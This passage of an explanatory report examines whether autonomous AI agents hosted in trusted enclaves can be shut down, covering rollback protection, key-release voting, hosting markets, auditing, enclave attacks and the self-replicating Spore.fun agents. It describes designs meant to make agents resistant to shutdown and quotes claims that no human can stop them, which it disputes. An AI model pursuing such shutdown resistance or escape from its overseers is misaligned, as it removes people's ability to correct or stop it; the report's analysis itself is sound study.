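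Nimble leaves the job of keeping the service running to ordinary software outside the enclaves, because Angel and colleagues reason that a hostile cloud company could refuse to run the customer's program anyway. This kept the trusted code to about 2,300 lines, compared with 55,500 for CCF, and helped them produce a computer-checked proof that the core protocol never accepts old data.

Rollback protection can itself stop an agent permanently. If two of the three endorsers crash, they lose their memories, and no majority can ever again confirm which file is the latest. An agent that requires this confirmation cannot resume, even if its wallet key and files are safe. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers keep their own snapshots and explicitly agree to restart from one. A deployer who has locked themselves out of the agent cannot agree to this unless they built in the option beforehand.

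### Restoring the right memory

ROTE and Nimble detect an old file but do not recover the latest one. Chu and colleagues write that detection turns a rollback attack into a denial of service. The host can no longer trick the payment agent into paying twice, but it can keep supplying an old file, and the agent will refuse to start each time.

Their system, Rollbaccine, also recovers the missing data. It sits between a confidential virtual machine and its disk and sends a backup machine a copy of every write. When a program marks a write as one that must survive a crash, Rollbaccine waits for the backup machine to confirm it. It copies other writes in the background. After an attack, it restores the disk to a state that an ordinary crash could have left, so existing programs need no changes. It slowed most test programs by no more than 19 per cent, but it slowed a simulated mail server that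 constantly forces data to disk by 71 per cent. On write-heavy work it was 208 times as fast as Nimble. The first host must not be able to switch off or roll back the backup machine.

Keeping several copies safe from rollback can take more machines than keeping them safe from crashes. The usual saving from enclaves, which lets 2*f* + 1 machines do the work of 3*f* + 1, assumes that no host can restore an old copy. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, worked out how many machines reliable shared storage needs without that assumption:

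n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1.

Here *k* is the number of faulty machines, *r* is how many of those may roll back, and *b* is the number of healthy machines that may restart and return. With two faulty machines that may both roll back and two healthy ones that may restart, the group needs seven machines, so the saving disappears. If healthy machines never restart, five are enough, because the group can ignore the memory of any machine that restarts. CCF and Signal similarly treat a restarted machine as a new member and give it fresh data from the others.

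During recovery, a restarted machine cannot safely copy the newest data from whichever members answer first, because several of them may be recovering too. Keshavarzi and colleagues found safety errors in some earlier designs. Their own protocol allows any number of machines to roll back as long as crashes aren't too frequent.

Sometimes an agent's owner has a good reason to restore an earlier state. The agent's memory might contain a false bank detail, or an update might have damaged its files, and a system that blocks every rollback would preserve the error. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Rebound that blocks unauthorised rollbacks but allows those that meet a stated policy, so whoever writes the policy can decide when the agent loses recent memories.

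### Who can refuse a restart

Backups prevent a single host from making a halt permanent, but the people who control key release may be able to block recovery, depending on the voting rules as well as the technology. CCF's standard rules require a strict majority of members to approve a decision, but the members can set a different threshold for recovery shares. In a consortium of seven that needs five shares, three members could keep the records locked after a disaster even if the other four voted to open them. A consortium can also let one operator add and remove machines alone.

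The same people often decide which code may receive the keys, and this can give them more power than a host has. A host can stop the payment agent but cannot read its wallet key. Under CCF's standard rules, four of seven members could approve a new program that receives the key and sends it to them. CCF records proposals and votes publicly, so outsiders could see what happened, though possibly after the money was gone. Howard and colleagues warn members to check each proposal for anything that would expose confidential data.

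A deployer could prevent this by fixing one fingerprint forever, but then nobody could repair a security flaw in the agent. Signal prohibits its servers from passing secrets to a different version of the code. Users' phones move the data instead, and an update takes about 90 days to reach everyone. An agent without an outside client can't move its data this way, so it can be updated only if someone has the power to approve its next version.

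Whoever controls key release cannot use that control to stop a running agent, because the agent already has the key in memory. They can withhold the key at the next restart, which may come as soon as the server needs a security update. If the service uses leases, the people who run it can also stop the agent at the end of any lease by not renewing it.

Blockchain projects try to avoid giving a small group the power to withhold an agent's keys. Nine of the 72 applications that Briongos and colleagues studied, including those of Oasis and Phala, rely on a decentralised ledger to prevent rollback and duplicates. No single operator can then withhold a key, but the agent can restart only if enough operators keep the ledger running. Its restart also depends on whoever can change the ledger's rules.

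None of these arrangements provides a computer to run the agent on. In Dang and Chang's design, the cloud company alone decides whether to start a new copy, and the running copies then determine whether it receives the secret. Howard and colleagues assume that CCF's operators will not deliberately try to make it unavailable. If the payment agent's host halts it at eleven, someone must still rent another server, load the program and connect it to the network in time for the noon payment, even if every key holder is ready to help.

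## Hosting markets and cloud providers in practice

If a host shuts down an agent, the deployer can look for another server on a hosting market. Machine owners advertise servers there, customers rent them, and a blockchain records the deals and holds the money. The builders of these markets want every host to be replaceable. How replaceable a host is in practice depends on what it loses by abandoning a deal and on how many separate companies own the machines.

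### From listing to payment

Akash Network runs a general market for computing power. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes a rental in these steps:

1. The customer posts an order on the blockchain, stating how much memory, storage and processing power the program needs.
2. Each host's software checks whether it can fill the order and bids automatically. Most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds.
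3. The customer accepts a bid, which creates a lease with a price per block. The blockchain adds a block about every six seconds.
4. The customer sends the program's details directly to the host, which starts it.
5. The host collects its rent from an escrow account, a deposit that the customer has set aside and can top up.

If the escrow account runs out of money, the host stops the program, and the customer needs a new deployment to start it again. An agent therefore stops running if nobody pays for its hosting, even when the host is willing to continue.

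Akash Network completed its support for enclaves in July 2026. Under its *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, a customer asks for an enclave on the processor alone or on the processor and a GPU. The host's hardware determines whether the enclave uses AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX.

Marlin's market, Oyster, has offered only enclaves from the start and chooses the host automatically. According to Marlin's *Provisioning an instance*, a host lists a type of machine with a price per second and posts a bond in POND, Marlin's token. The customer sets a maximum price and provides a URL where any host can download the program. The market picks the cheapest host with enough free bond and locks part of that bond for the job, so the host cannot pledge the same tokens to two customers. A host that wants to quit must announce it and keep serving through a cool-down period.

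Oasis runs a hosting market for programs it calls ROFL apps. Anyone can register as a host without an identity check, according to Oasis' *ROFL Node*, and hosts may limit an offer to named customers. Oasis' *Manage ROFL Apps* warns that customers pay in advance and get no refund for the rest of the term if they cancel. Phala, which hosts the self-replicating agents of the Spore.fun experiment, pays GPU owners in newly issued tokens for the use of their hardware. According to Phala's *Introduction*, the reward depends on the type of GPU and its time online, and is paid hourly.

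| Market | Enclaves | Host's deposit | Who checks the service | What a failing host loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX | Held only while a bid or lease is active | The customer | Rent and reputation |
| Marlin Oyster | AWS Nitro | Bond locked for each job | Randomly assigned auditors | Bond and the job |
| Oasis ROFL | Intel SGX or TDX | 100 tokens, returned when the host leaves | The customer | Future rent |
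| Phala (GPUs) | Intel TDX with a GPU | 1,250 to 2,250 vPHA tokens per GPU, returned on a proper exit | Phala's team | Rewards and its place in the network |

Until recently, Akash hosts could end a lease at any moment. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, completed in June 2026, says this was changed because immediate closure could destroy a customer's data and customers couldn't tell which hosts would give them time to move. Customer and host can now agree on a notice period of one hour to 30 days. Until that period ends, the blockchain rejects the host's attempts to close the lease, and the customer keeps paying full rent.

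The notice period applies to ending the lease, but it doesn't prevent a host from unplugging the machine. This would break the agreement and still stop the agent, and the customer would keep paying rent until they closed the lease. If the customer closes the lease, the market automatically posts a new order. If the host closes it after giving notice, the deployment pauses until the customer reopens the bidding, so an agent would stay off if its deployer wasn't paying attention.

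Akash advises customers whose host has stopped responding to wait 15 to 30 minutes in case the fault is temporary, then redeploy elsewhere. If the payment agent's host disappeared at 11:40, a deployer following this advice would start looking for a new host between 11:55 and 12:10. Akash requires uptime above 99 per cent for its category of established hosts, which still allows about seven hours of downtime a month.

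### How auditors check an enclave

Marlin has the most elaborate of the four checks. Marlin's *Monitoring protocol for Oyster Instances* divides time into long periods called epochs and works as follows:

1. At the start of an epoch, each enclave generates a random number, which the host cannot see until shortly after the epoch ends.
2. The market assigns a changing group of auditors to each enclave. Auditors post bonds too.
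3. At short intervals, each auditor sends the enclave a request through Tor, a network that hides where a message came from.
4. The enclave replies with a single bit, calculated from the auditor's address, the time interval and the secret number. The auditor posts the bit on the blockchain.
5. After the epoch, the host publishes the secret number with an attestation, and anyone can work out what each bit should have been.

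An auditor that skips the work has to guess each bit, with an even chance of being right. Its chance of guessing 20 bits correctly is about one in a million, and it loses its bond if it gets one wrong. If most of an enclave's auditors report that it was silent, anyone can challenge the host and receive part of the host's bond. The penalty grows with the length of the outage.

The system can prove that an enclave answered a request, but not that it failed to answer. When an auditor reports no response, Marlin concedes that nobody can reliably tell whether the enclave missed the request or the auditor never sent it. Marlin therefore assumes that at least two thirds of all auditors are honest and that random assignment spreads the rest thinly.

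That protection depends on the size of each group, which the protocol doesn't specify. If a third of all auditors are dishonest, they hold a majority in about 21 per cent of randomly chosen groups of five and 9 per cent of groups of fifteen. A dishonest majority doesn't know the secret number, so it cannot make a stopped enclave appear to be running, but it can take an honest host's bond. Marlin worries that someone could hire auditors to do this to drive a competitor out of business.

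Selective censorship is harder to catch. A host might let auditors' requests through while blocking everyone else's, which Marlin calls an open problem. Encryption and Tor make an audit look like an ordinary request, but Marlin admits that the traffic's routing and timing may still reveal the auditors. The host could block the payment agent without recognising auditors at all, because audits test whether the enclave answers incoming requests, and the agent has to send a payment out. The host could let every incoming request through and block only the connections that the agent opens.

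If auditors detect an outage, Marlin tries to assign the job to another host. Marlin's *Security Guarantees* states that an enclave's saved data cannot yet move to the new host, so reassignment mainly helps programs that keep no data or can recover it from outside. The payment agent would restart with no record of paid invoices, and without its wallet key unless a separate service held a copy.

### What a bond can deter

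A host that cares only about money stops serving when it gains more by stopping than it expects to lose:

G > pB + R.

Here *G* is the gain from stopping, *B* is the bond the host could lose, *p* is the probability of losing it, and *R* is the future rent the host gives up. Suppose a host has a 90 per cent chance of losing a $2,000 bond and would give up $500 in rent. The threshold is 0.9 × $2,000 + $500, or $2,300. The host would therefore come out ahead by accepting $2,500 to keep the payment agent offline until noon, but not by accepting $2,000.

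The threshold falls to $1,400 if the bond is in tokens whose price halves, and to $1,000 if the chance of a penalty is only 25 per cent. An example from outside the hosting markets suggests that penalties are sometimes not applied. He and Li (2022), in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, studied Ethereum, where operators of machines that help run the blockchain also post bonds, and found that more than 75 per cent of punishable actions had not led to slashing. They were still investigating whether errors in their data source explained part of this.

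On markets that do not slash deposits for downtime, a host that goes offline loses only the rent, so the threshold in the example is $500. Oasis describes its deposit as protection against spam registrations. Phala says its earlier network penalized unresponsive machines by cutting the score that determined their earnings. Under its current rules, the team documents a GPU's failings and can remove it from the network, which ends its rewards. Phala calls the collateral a basis for punishing hosts "if needed", but the penalty it specifies is removal.

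A fixed bond also doesn't vary with the value of the customer's program. Suppose a rival would make $50,000 if the payment agent missed its deadline and the supplier cancelled the order. The bond would have to be $55,000 to deter a host from accepting a bribe of that size, assuming the same rent and the same 90 per cent chance of a penalty. Marlin acknowledges that slashing won't stop a host whose profit exceeds the penalty, and advises developers to design for crashes and run several copies.

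Larger bonds cost honest hosts more, because they can lose them too. Marlin treats a crash as the host's fault, even if it only prevents the host from publishing the secret number at the end of an epoch, because the host promised availability. The strictness is justified because outages and deliberate halts look alike from outside. If the market excused every host that reported a power cut, a host could halt deliberately and avoid the penalty by reporting one. But if an honest host has a 5 per cent chance each year of an outage long enough to cost it the whole bond, and again a 90 per cent chance of a penalty when that happens, a $2,000 bond costs it $90 a year on average. A $55,000 bond costs it $2,475, which it has to recover through the rent.

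The customer's own program can crash through no fault of the host. Marlin keeps its platform software separate from that program so that a crash shouldn't take down the whole enclave. Much of Comrade Coop's *Uptime staking design*, a proposal for another hosting system, covers how to prove that an outage was the host's fault and not the customer's.

Strict penalties favour hosts with backup power, spare network lines and enough money to absorb a loss. These hosts are mostly large data centres or people who rent from them.

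### How many independent hosts there are

A single company may be able to shut down a market that lists many hosts. Marlin lets anyone join as a host, but its enclaves are AWS Nitro Enclaves, so every host rents from Amazon. On Oasis, nobody checks identities, so one person can register as several hosts. The software can also run several copies of an app on a single server. If a deployer starts three copies there without choosing the machines, one host may control all three, and the copies would then protect against a software crash but not against the host.

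In 2026, an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, compared the available providers in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The comparison covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google, two smaller hosting companies (OVH and OpenMetal), and Phala. The first five own data-centre machines, while Phala runs largely on other companies' machines. Most crypto projects that rent from the three largest clouds use Google. The list leaves out other companies that rent out suitable servers, but it is still short for an industry that advertises independence from any single operator.

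The engineer distinguishes permissionless networks from decentralised ones, which builders often confuse. A network is permissionless if anyone can add a machine to it, but it can still be centralised, for example if every machine happens to be a virtual machine in one of Google's US data centres. Google could then stop the whole network, even though it never joined and may not know the network exists.

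Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing now helps build nearly half of all Ethereum blocks. BuilderNet, one of the networks that do this, admits only approved operators.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, badly weakened the case for open networks as an answer to this concentration. The builders of those networks had argued that if enclaves protect secrets from the machine's owner, the owner's identity shouldn't matter, and anyone with a suitable processor could host an agent at home.

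Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all require access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes how a TEE.fail attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard and also takes control of the operating system. A hostile host can do both. Server processors always encrypt identical data stored in the same place to the same pattern, so the attacker can watch for repeats and work out secret keys, including the one that signs attestations. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on DDR5, the type in current servers, and defeats the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

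*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap, disclosed on 30 September, needed less than $1,000 of equipment and 45 minutes to extract a signing key from an SGX server. WireTap's discoverers then used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves for privacy, and received its master secret. TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October, cost a similar amount and took about 15 minutes. Its discoverers forged a TDX attestation with meaningless contents, and Intel's checking software gave it the highest trust rating.

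An attacker can steal an agent's money without touching the agent's own server. Suppose that, as a backup in case its host stops it, the payment agent uses a key-release service that gives its wallet key to any enclave with the right fingerprint. Someone with a server at home can extract that server's signing key, forge an attestation for the agent's code, and ask for the wallet key. The forged attestation has a valid signature from a real Intel processor's key, so the service sends the wallet key.

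Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside their threat models. Intel cannot fix the memory encryption with a software update, so affected processors will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. WireTap recommends "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes". According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either already screened its hosts or started to, instead of admitting anyone with a valid attestation.

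This excluded home hosts from enclave networks. Secret Network now lets machines on Microsoft's cloud join without individual approval, while the owner of any other machine must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote. Phala tells applicants that its team checks each new GPU machine by hand before it can register, though it says this is because its automatic checks are unfinished.

### Proof of Cloud

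Phala (2025) responded to TEE.fail on the day of the disclosure. It said its customers were safe because its machines were in professionally managed data centres, at OVH and elsewhere, with biometric locks and video surveillance. It also conceded that an attestation identifies the program but does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

Proof of Cloud is an attempt to supply the missing fact. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as cryptographic proof that a protected program runs on hardware within a known provider's infrastructure. Deployers already rely on the data centre's owner not to attack the machine physically. Proof of Cloud makes that owner identifiable, so that a customer can decide whether to trust it. Four versions exist in some form:

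| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The data centre's owner | The owner signs an identity number that also appears in the machine's attestations | Leaves the host's software unchecked |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre's owner, through a separate security chip | The chip and the enclave record overlapping measurements, which a customer compares | Takes more work to install |
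| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several companies together | Members inspect a machine and enter its identity in a shared registry | People have to check every processor |
| Google's host registry | Google | Anyone can look up a processor's identity number | Covers only Google's machines |

At the Alliance's first official ceremony, in late 2025, members attested five machines at OVH and Leaseweb, another hosting company, with a sixth to follow (zkVerify, 2025). No member can change the registry alone. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Phala, Oasis and Secret Network among the members, so some of the companies that vouch for machines also have networks that depend on those machines. In 2026, the Ritual engineer found that the public still could not search the registry. Google's registry is open to anyone, and Flashbots, a company that develops Ethereum infrastructure, has added the lookup to its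 attestation checks.

None of these schemes monitors a machine continuously. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data-centre owner could carry an endorsed machine out of the building. The machine would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the owner updated its inventory.

Endorsement also creates a new way to stop an agent. Phala promises that its version can immediately revoke the endorsement of moved or compromised hardware. Under Intel's scheme, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity number and invalidates the old endorsement. The owner could withdraw its endorsement without turning the machine off. A supplier that insists on Proof of Cloud would then reject the payment agent, and a key-release service with the same rule would refuse it after the next restart.

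A reader of the Ritual engineer's assessment objected that it recommends a few large cloud companies after explaining why enclaves can't be trusted against a government. The engineer answered that the recommendation deals with physical attackers, whom those companies keep out, and conceded that legal pressure remains. That pressure matters more for shutdown than for secrecy, because a court can easily identify a company like Google and order it to turn off a machine.

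### Bans, outages and orders

The largest documented removal of blockchain machines by a hosting company happened on 2 November 2022, when the German company Hetzner cut off servers running the Solana blockchain. The removal did not involve enclaves. About a thousand of the machines that maintain Solana went offline, and together they held roughly a fifth of the network's voting weight. Hetzner had said publicly that August that its terms prohibited running blockchain nodes. Solana kept working because it stops only if machines with more than a third of the voting weight are offline.

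Hetzner could recognise the kind of software from outside, so it needed no secret, no court order and no view of what any particular customer was doing. An enclave would not have protected those machines. The blockchain as a whole kept running only because its operators had replicated it across enough other companies. If Hetzner's share had been twice as large, its decision would have stopped Solana.

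The AWS outage of October 2025 shows a different weakness. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, a fault in automated software erased the network address of a central database service in Amazon's Virginia region. The database was back in under three hours. According to Amazon, virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones in the region until about fourteen hours after the fault began.

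This wasn't an attack on enclaves either, but Nitro Enclaves run on the same rented machines, so it matters for recovery plans. An agent that was already running could have carried on if it didn't need the failed services. A deployer whose agent had stopped that morning might have had the key, the program and the money for rent, but found no machine in that region to restart it on. Moving the job to another Marlin host would not have helped if that host also rented machines in that region.

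A disaster at a data centre can also take hosts offline. On 10 March 2021, a fire destroyed one of OVH's four data centres in Strasbourg and damaged another, and OVH had to switch off the remaining two. Seven hosts on that site would have gone down together, whatever their owners intended, and each would have been liable to lose its bond under Marlin's rules.

Legal pressure can have the same effect on a healthy machine. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. The dispute concerned email and office software, so it is only an analogy for enclave agents, but it shows that a large provider may cut off a customer based on its own reading of the law, and that a customer with lawyers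 can sometimes get the decision reversed. An agent with an anonymous deployer may have nobody to go to court for it.

Enclaves do help against legal demands for data. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the company to tell the customer. A working enclave makes it much harder for the company to hand over what is inside, although the engineer warns that the company still controls the surrounding firmware and network. The company can still obey an order to stop serving in seconds, because doing so requires nothing from inside the enclave.

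Deployers can spread copies across companies and countries, but the quorum limits how many copies can safely be in one place. Suppose seven copies of the payment agent need a quorum of four. If three run at Amazon, two at Google and two at Microsoft, no single company can stop the agent, because at least four copies would remain. But all three companies are American, so one government could reach all seven copies. Adding a second country isn't enough, because one of the two would still have at least four copies, and losing four stops the agent. The deployer needs at least three countries, with no more than three copies in each.

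The Ritual engineer points out that having more operators makes a wrong result easier to notice, but it also makes the wallet key easier to steal if each machine holds a full copy. Splitting the key among the seven machines would slow each payment and make the agent rely on more network connections to meet its noon deadline.

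## Deployed agents and what their builders report

An agent with copies at several companies in three countries would be hard for any one host to stop. Two early projects were much less spread out. TEE_HEE, a social media agent launched in October 2024, ran on a single machine. The self-replicating agents of Spore.fun, launched that December, ran on servers from one company, Phala, whose team had created the experiment.

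Most of what outsiders know about how these agents stop comes from their builders. Builders know their systems best, but many also sell the technology or hold tokens whose price depends on it, so their admissions that someone can switch an agent off deserve more weight than their claims that nobody can.

### TEE_HEE's single machine

The TEE_HEE agent ran in a TDX virtual machine under Dstack, a software framework that runs ordinary packaged programs inside an enclave. The virtual machine had no administrator login or remote-access program. According to Nous Research, an administrator could not inspect or influence it "except by stopping the VM entirely". The agent's makers added that it ran on only one machine and that they could "pull the power plug" on it.

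The builders described no second copy on another machine and no backup of the wallet key, which they designed never to leave the enclave. If the machine had failed permanently, the money in the wallet might have been lost.

The host, OpenRouter and X could each stop TEE_HEE from posting. The language model ran outside the enclave, and the agent reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. The agent published its posts through X. Because TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes, a follower would have noticed a stoppage within about an hour, but would not have known which of the three had caused it.

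It is also unclear who the host was. Nous Research wrote as if the makers controlled the machine, while Phala Network's *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025) states that the agent ran "inside Phala TEE". Dstack is closely tied to Phala, so that phrase could refer to the Dstack software or to a server that Phala supplied. If Phala supplied the server, it too could have shut the agent down.

### Interviews with builders

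For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people with experience deploying "decentralized AI agents", their term for language-model agents that run on blockchains or in enclaves. They emailed known developers, then asked interviewees to refer them to others (snowball sampling). Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered the person's motives, the technical obstacles, and what might happen if something went wrong. The researchers also transcribed ten public recordings of talks and panels, each 17 to 56 minutes long. Eight came from the Agentic Ethereum 2025 Summit, and interviewees recommended the other two.

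Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that referrals tend to bring in people with similar backgrounds or employers. Five of the 13 worked for cloud or infrastructure companies, and the rest were mostly other developers, researchers and founders. The list includes no regulators and nobody recruited as an agent's customer. The interviews are useful for learning which ways of stopping an agent builders know about, but they can't show how many agents have a particular weakness or how often anyone has used it.

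One of the four interviewees who spoke about stopping agents, a developer at a cloud provider, said that "we" had added a kill switch to Spore.fun. If the total market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, a health score triggers the switch, and "the TEE server stops running that agent".

A developer at an organisation that works on blockchain risk said that their team remained legally responsible for whatever a coin did because they controlled its "liveliness", even though somebody else had launched it. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that developers link legal responsibility to control over the infrastructure that keeps an agent running. This is one developer's understanding of the law, and no court had ruled on it, but it shows that the team believed it could keep the system going or let it stop.

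A game developer thought that an agent whose logic sat entirely in blockchain contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but said that most of today's agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". An API is a connection through which one program uses another's service, such as a language model. Two other interviewees also named cutting off this support as a way to deactivate an agent. A manager at a financial software company explained that this works because neither the models nor the logic that links them is on the blockchain.

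Nobody in the study counted how many agents would collapse, so "most" is an informed impression. That share can also change as developers replace rented models with ones they run themselves. Hu and colleagues mention Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, whose trained weights anyone can download. If the payment agent ran one of these inside its own enclave, no model provider could refuse to serve it, though the host could still block its messages.

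A second cloud developer said it is very difficult to prove that someone has "irreversibly shut down" an agent and that it will not start again. Attestation can show that a program is running in an enclave, but it cannot rule out that a copy is running somewhere.

If the payment agent's deployer announces that the agent has shut down for good, the enclave could sign a final statement that it has erased its wallet key. But the old host might still have a sealed copy of the key on disk, and a key-release service might give the key to any new enclave with the right code. Even if every known holder promised to delete its copy, outsiders would have no proof that the list of holders was complete. It would be easier to make the agent harmless by moving the money out of its wallet and having its suppliers reject its signature, so that any copy still running could not pay anyone.

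### Whether a deployer can have a kill switch

In their discussion, Hu and colleagues go further than their interviewees, writing that deployers cannot shut down these agents after launching them on such infrastructure and that "no higher power can control or shut them down". Their comparison lists a kill switch for centralised agents and "No by Default" for decentralised ones.

People disagree partly because they expect the kill switch to be in different places. The second cloud developer told Hu and colleagues that "it's very difficult to have a kill-switch inside a TEE", and they add the condition that nobody has deliberately built one in. This is true of the agent's own program, because the deployer cannot add a stop command later without changing the fingerprint. But the host can stop the agent without such a command. The interviews therefore support the narrower claim that a deployer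 who does not run the server, and who built in no way to stop the agent, may be unable to stop it without help from the host or another company the agent depends on.

Hu and colleagues also argue that a built-in kill switch defeats the purpose of these agents because it leaves a human in control. But if an agent runs on one rented server, the host can already shut it down. A built-in switch determines who else can do so, and under what rules.

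Several interviewees wanted such rules. The second cloud developer proposed human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. The creator of a blockchain social app suggested that a counselor or a group of key holders could approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it. The developer who described Spore.fun's kill switch said that, under their key management system, a single key, several keys together or a vote by an organisation's members could control an agent's updates and execution. These arrangements could be more selective than cutting an agent's power, for example by blocking one suspicious payment and letting the others through.

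### Who could stop a Spore.fun agent

Spore.fun is the most closely studied of these cases. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,232 posts that Spore.fun's original agent made between January and April 2025. They also traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each.

Phala's founder, Marvin Tong, and his team opened the experiment to the public on 25 December 2024. Each agent began by issuing its own cryptocurrency token and promoting it on X. If the token reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring with randomly altered copies of its settings. If the token failed, the agent was supposed to destroy itself and return its remaining money to a common treasury.

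The agents needed money to rent enclaves from Phala, the company that had created them. Phala states that its "TEE servers host AI operations" for the project, and Hu and Rong also say the agents ran in Phala's enclave cluster. Phala's team was therefore both deployer and host operator. Since Phala relies heavily on other companies' machines, another company may also have been a host operator.

Hu and Rong report that the developers had a "killswitch" that could "terminate any agent at will". X could also silence an agent without access to its server. It limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools, and in April 2025 introduced a policy that allowed it to suspend accounts it considered inauthentic. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents' sovereignty was provisional.

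Later descriptions of the experiment leave this out. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) cites the Spore.fun study as documenting agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them". Botao Amber Hu is an author of both papers. The study supports the claim that an outsider could not reach into a working enclave to change an agent or take its keys, but it contradicts the claim that nobody could stop one.

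Accounts of the stopping rule also differ:

| Account | What triggers the stop | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun's published rules | Failure | The agent destroys itself |
| Hu and Rong | The token does not reach $500,000 in a set time, for example 14 days | The agent's programmed self-destruction |
| The developer in Hu and colleagues | The token's total value falls for two weeks | The TEE server |

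The published rules come from a list by 0xjs, a cryptocurrency writer. *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (Tong, 2024), an edited version of the founder's launch post, also describes failed agents as destroying themselves.

The two detailed versions would stop different agents. An agent whose token stayed at $300,000 for its first two weeks would fail the test in the case study but pass the one in the interview, because the token's value had not fallen. If the token instead reached $900,000 and then fell to $700,000 over two weeks, the agent would pass the case study's test and fail the interview's. The team may have changed the rule or used both, or somebody may have simplified it in conversation.

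Where the rule ran matters more than the exact threshold. If it was part of the agent's attested program, outsiders could read it and check that every agent included it. If a server enforced it from outside the enclave, they could not check it this way, because the agent's attestation does not cover the host's software. The operator could then spare a failing agent or stop a healthy one. According to the interview, the final step happened on the server. It is unclear from the interview whether the software that calculated the health score ran in an enclave. If it did not, "self-destruction" is a misleading name, because the hosting company was switching off a customer.

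A rule that depends on a token's price also gives some power to people who have no access to the server. Under the version in the interview, traders who kept selling an agent's token for two weeks could have triggered the agent's shutdown. An enclave would not have prevented this, because the trading would have taken place on a public market.

### What happened to the Spore.fun agents

Traders interfered with the agents in another way soon after launch. Automated traders called snipers watched the public wallets that paid for new tokens. When an agent launched a token for its offspring, the snipers bought most of the initial supply in the same block of transactions.

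The developers released a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches and picked the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this was unfair, so the developers replaced it with a procedure that created launches one at a time and abandoned any with suspicious buying. Hu and Rong consider these repairs crucial to the survival of later generations. Phala nonetheless advertises that the agents "evolve without human intervention".

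The original agent eventually had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, named Adam and Eve, then six, four and one in the next three. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running. Its token had a total value of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072. At an assumed rent of $100 a day, the wallet balance would pay for a little over three years of hosting. The developers could still stop the agent, whatever its balance.

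Hu and Rong don't say why each agent stopped running. They mention the snipers, a collapse in the market for such tokens, and "external pressures" that limited further growth. Any of the 13 might have run out of money for rent, triggered the stopping rule or been shut down with the developers' kill switch. Hu and Rong also write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but in the family tree that label would belong to the original agent, the only one still running. The study therefore shows that the developers could stop an agent, but not how often they did.

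The 13 stopped agents are also weaker evidence than 13 independent cases would be. They had the same creators, hosting company and market, and similar code, so one change could have ended several of them. Shutdowns in one experiment cannot show how often hosts stop agents elsewhere, though a single working kill switch is enough to disprove the claim that no human could stop these agents.

Spore.fun also did not test what happens when a host acts against an agent whose deployer wants it to continue. Phala wanted the experiment to succeed, and it wrote the rules for ending an agent. A dispute between Phala and an independent deployer would have shown more about whether an agent could escape its host. Hu and Rong write that such agents can move between computing providers according to price and availability, and that this makes them highly resistant to a central shutdown. However, their reported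 results include no case of an agent that moved to another company's server and continued running.

### "Immortality" and its conditions

Ritual, the blockchain company whose engineer compared enclave providers, lists "immortality" among seven properties of autonomous agents. Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* uses the word in a limited sense, to mean that an agent "need not die with a single machine" if another machine can restart it under the same trust rules.

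Ritual acknowledges that enclaves alone do not achieve this. A network has to manage the agent's life cycle, determine who owns the agent and preserve its memory. A related property, "teleportability", is the ability to move between machines. It requires recoverable memory and an identity that a new enclave can take over. TEE_HEE, as its makers described it, did not meet these conditions because it depended on one machine. Ritual describes how its network is meant to meet them, but gives no example of an agent that lost its host and resumed on another.

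Ritual also wants agents to have models they can "keep, not merely rent", because a company can withdraw access to its API. Keeping its own model would remove one of the weaknesses the interviewees described, but an agent would still rent the computer that runs the model. Larger models also need more expensive hardware, which fewer hosts can supply.

Other builders present an agent's survival mainly as a matter of money. *TEE.CEO*, a post on Flashbots' forum, introduced an enclave agent that a team built at a hackathon in Bangkok in 2024. According to the post, the agent "lives and dies by her compute credits", although the credits were still in development. Hu and colleagues similarly write that agents can run forever as long as they can pay for computing. Agents do need to pay, but being able to pay doesn't guarantee that they keep running, because a host can refuse the money.

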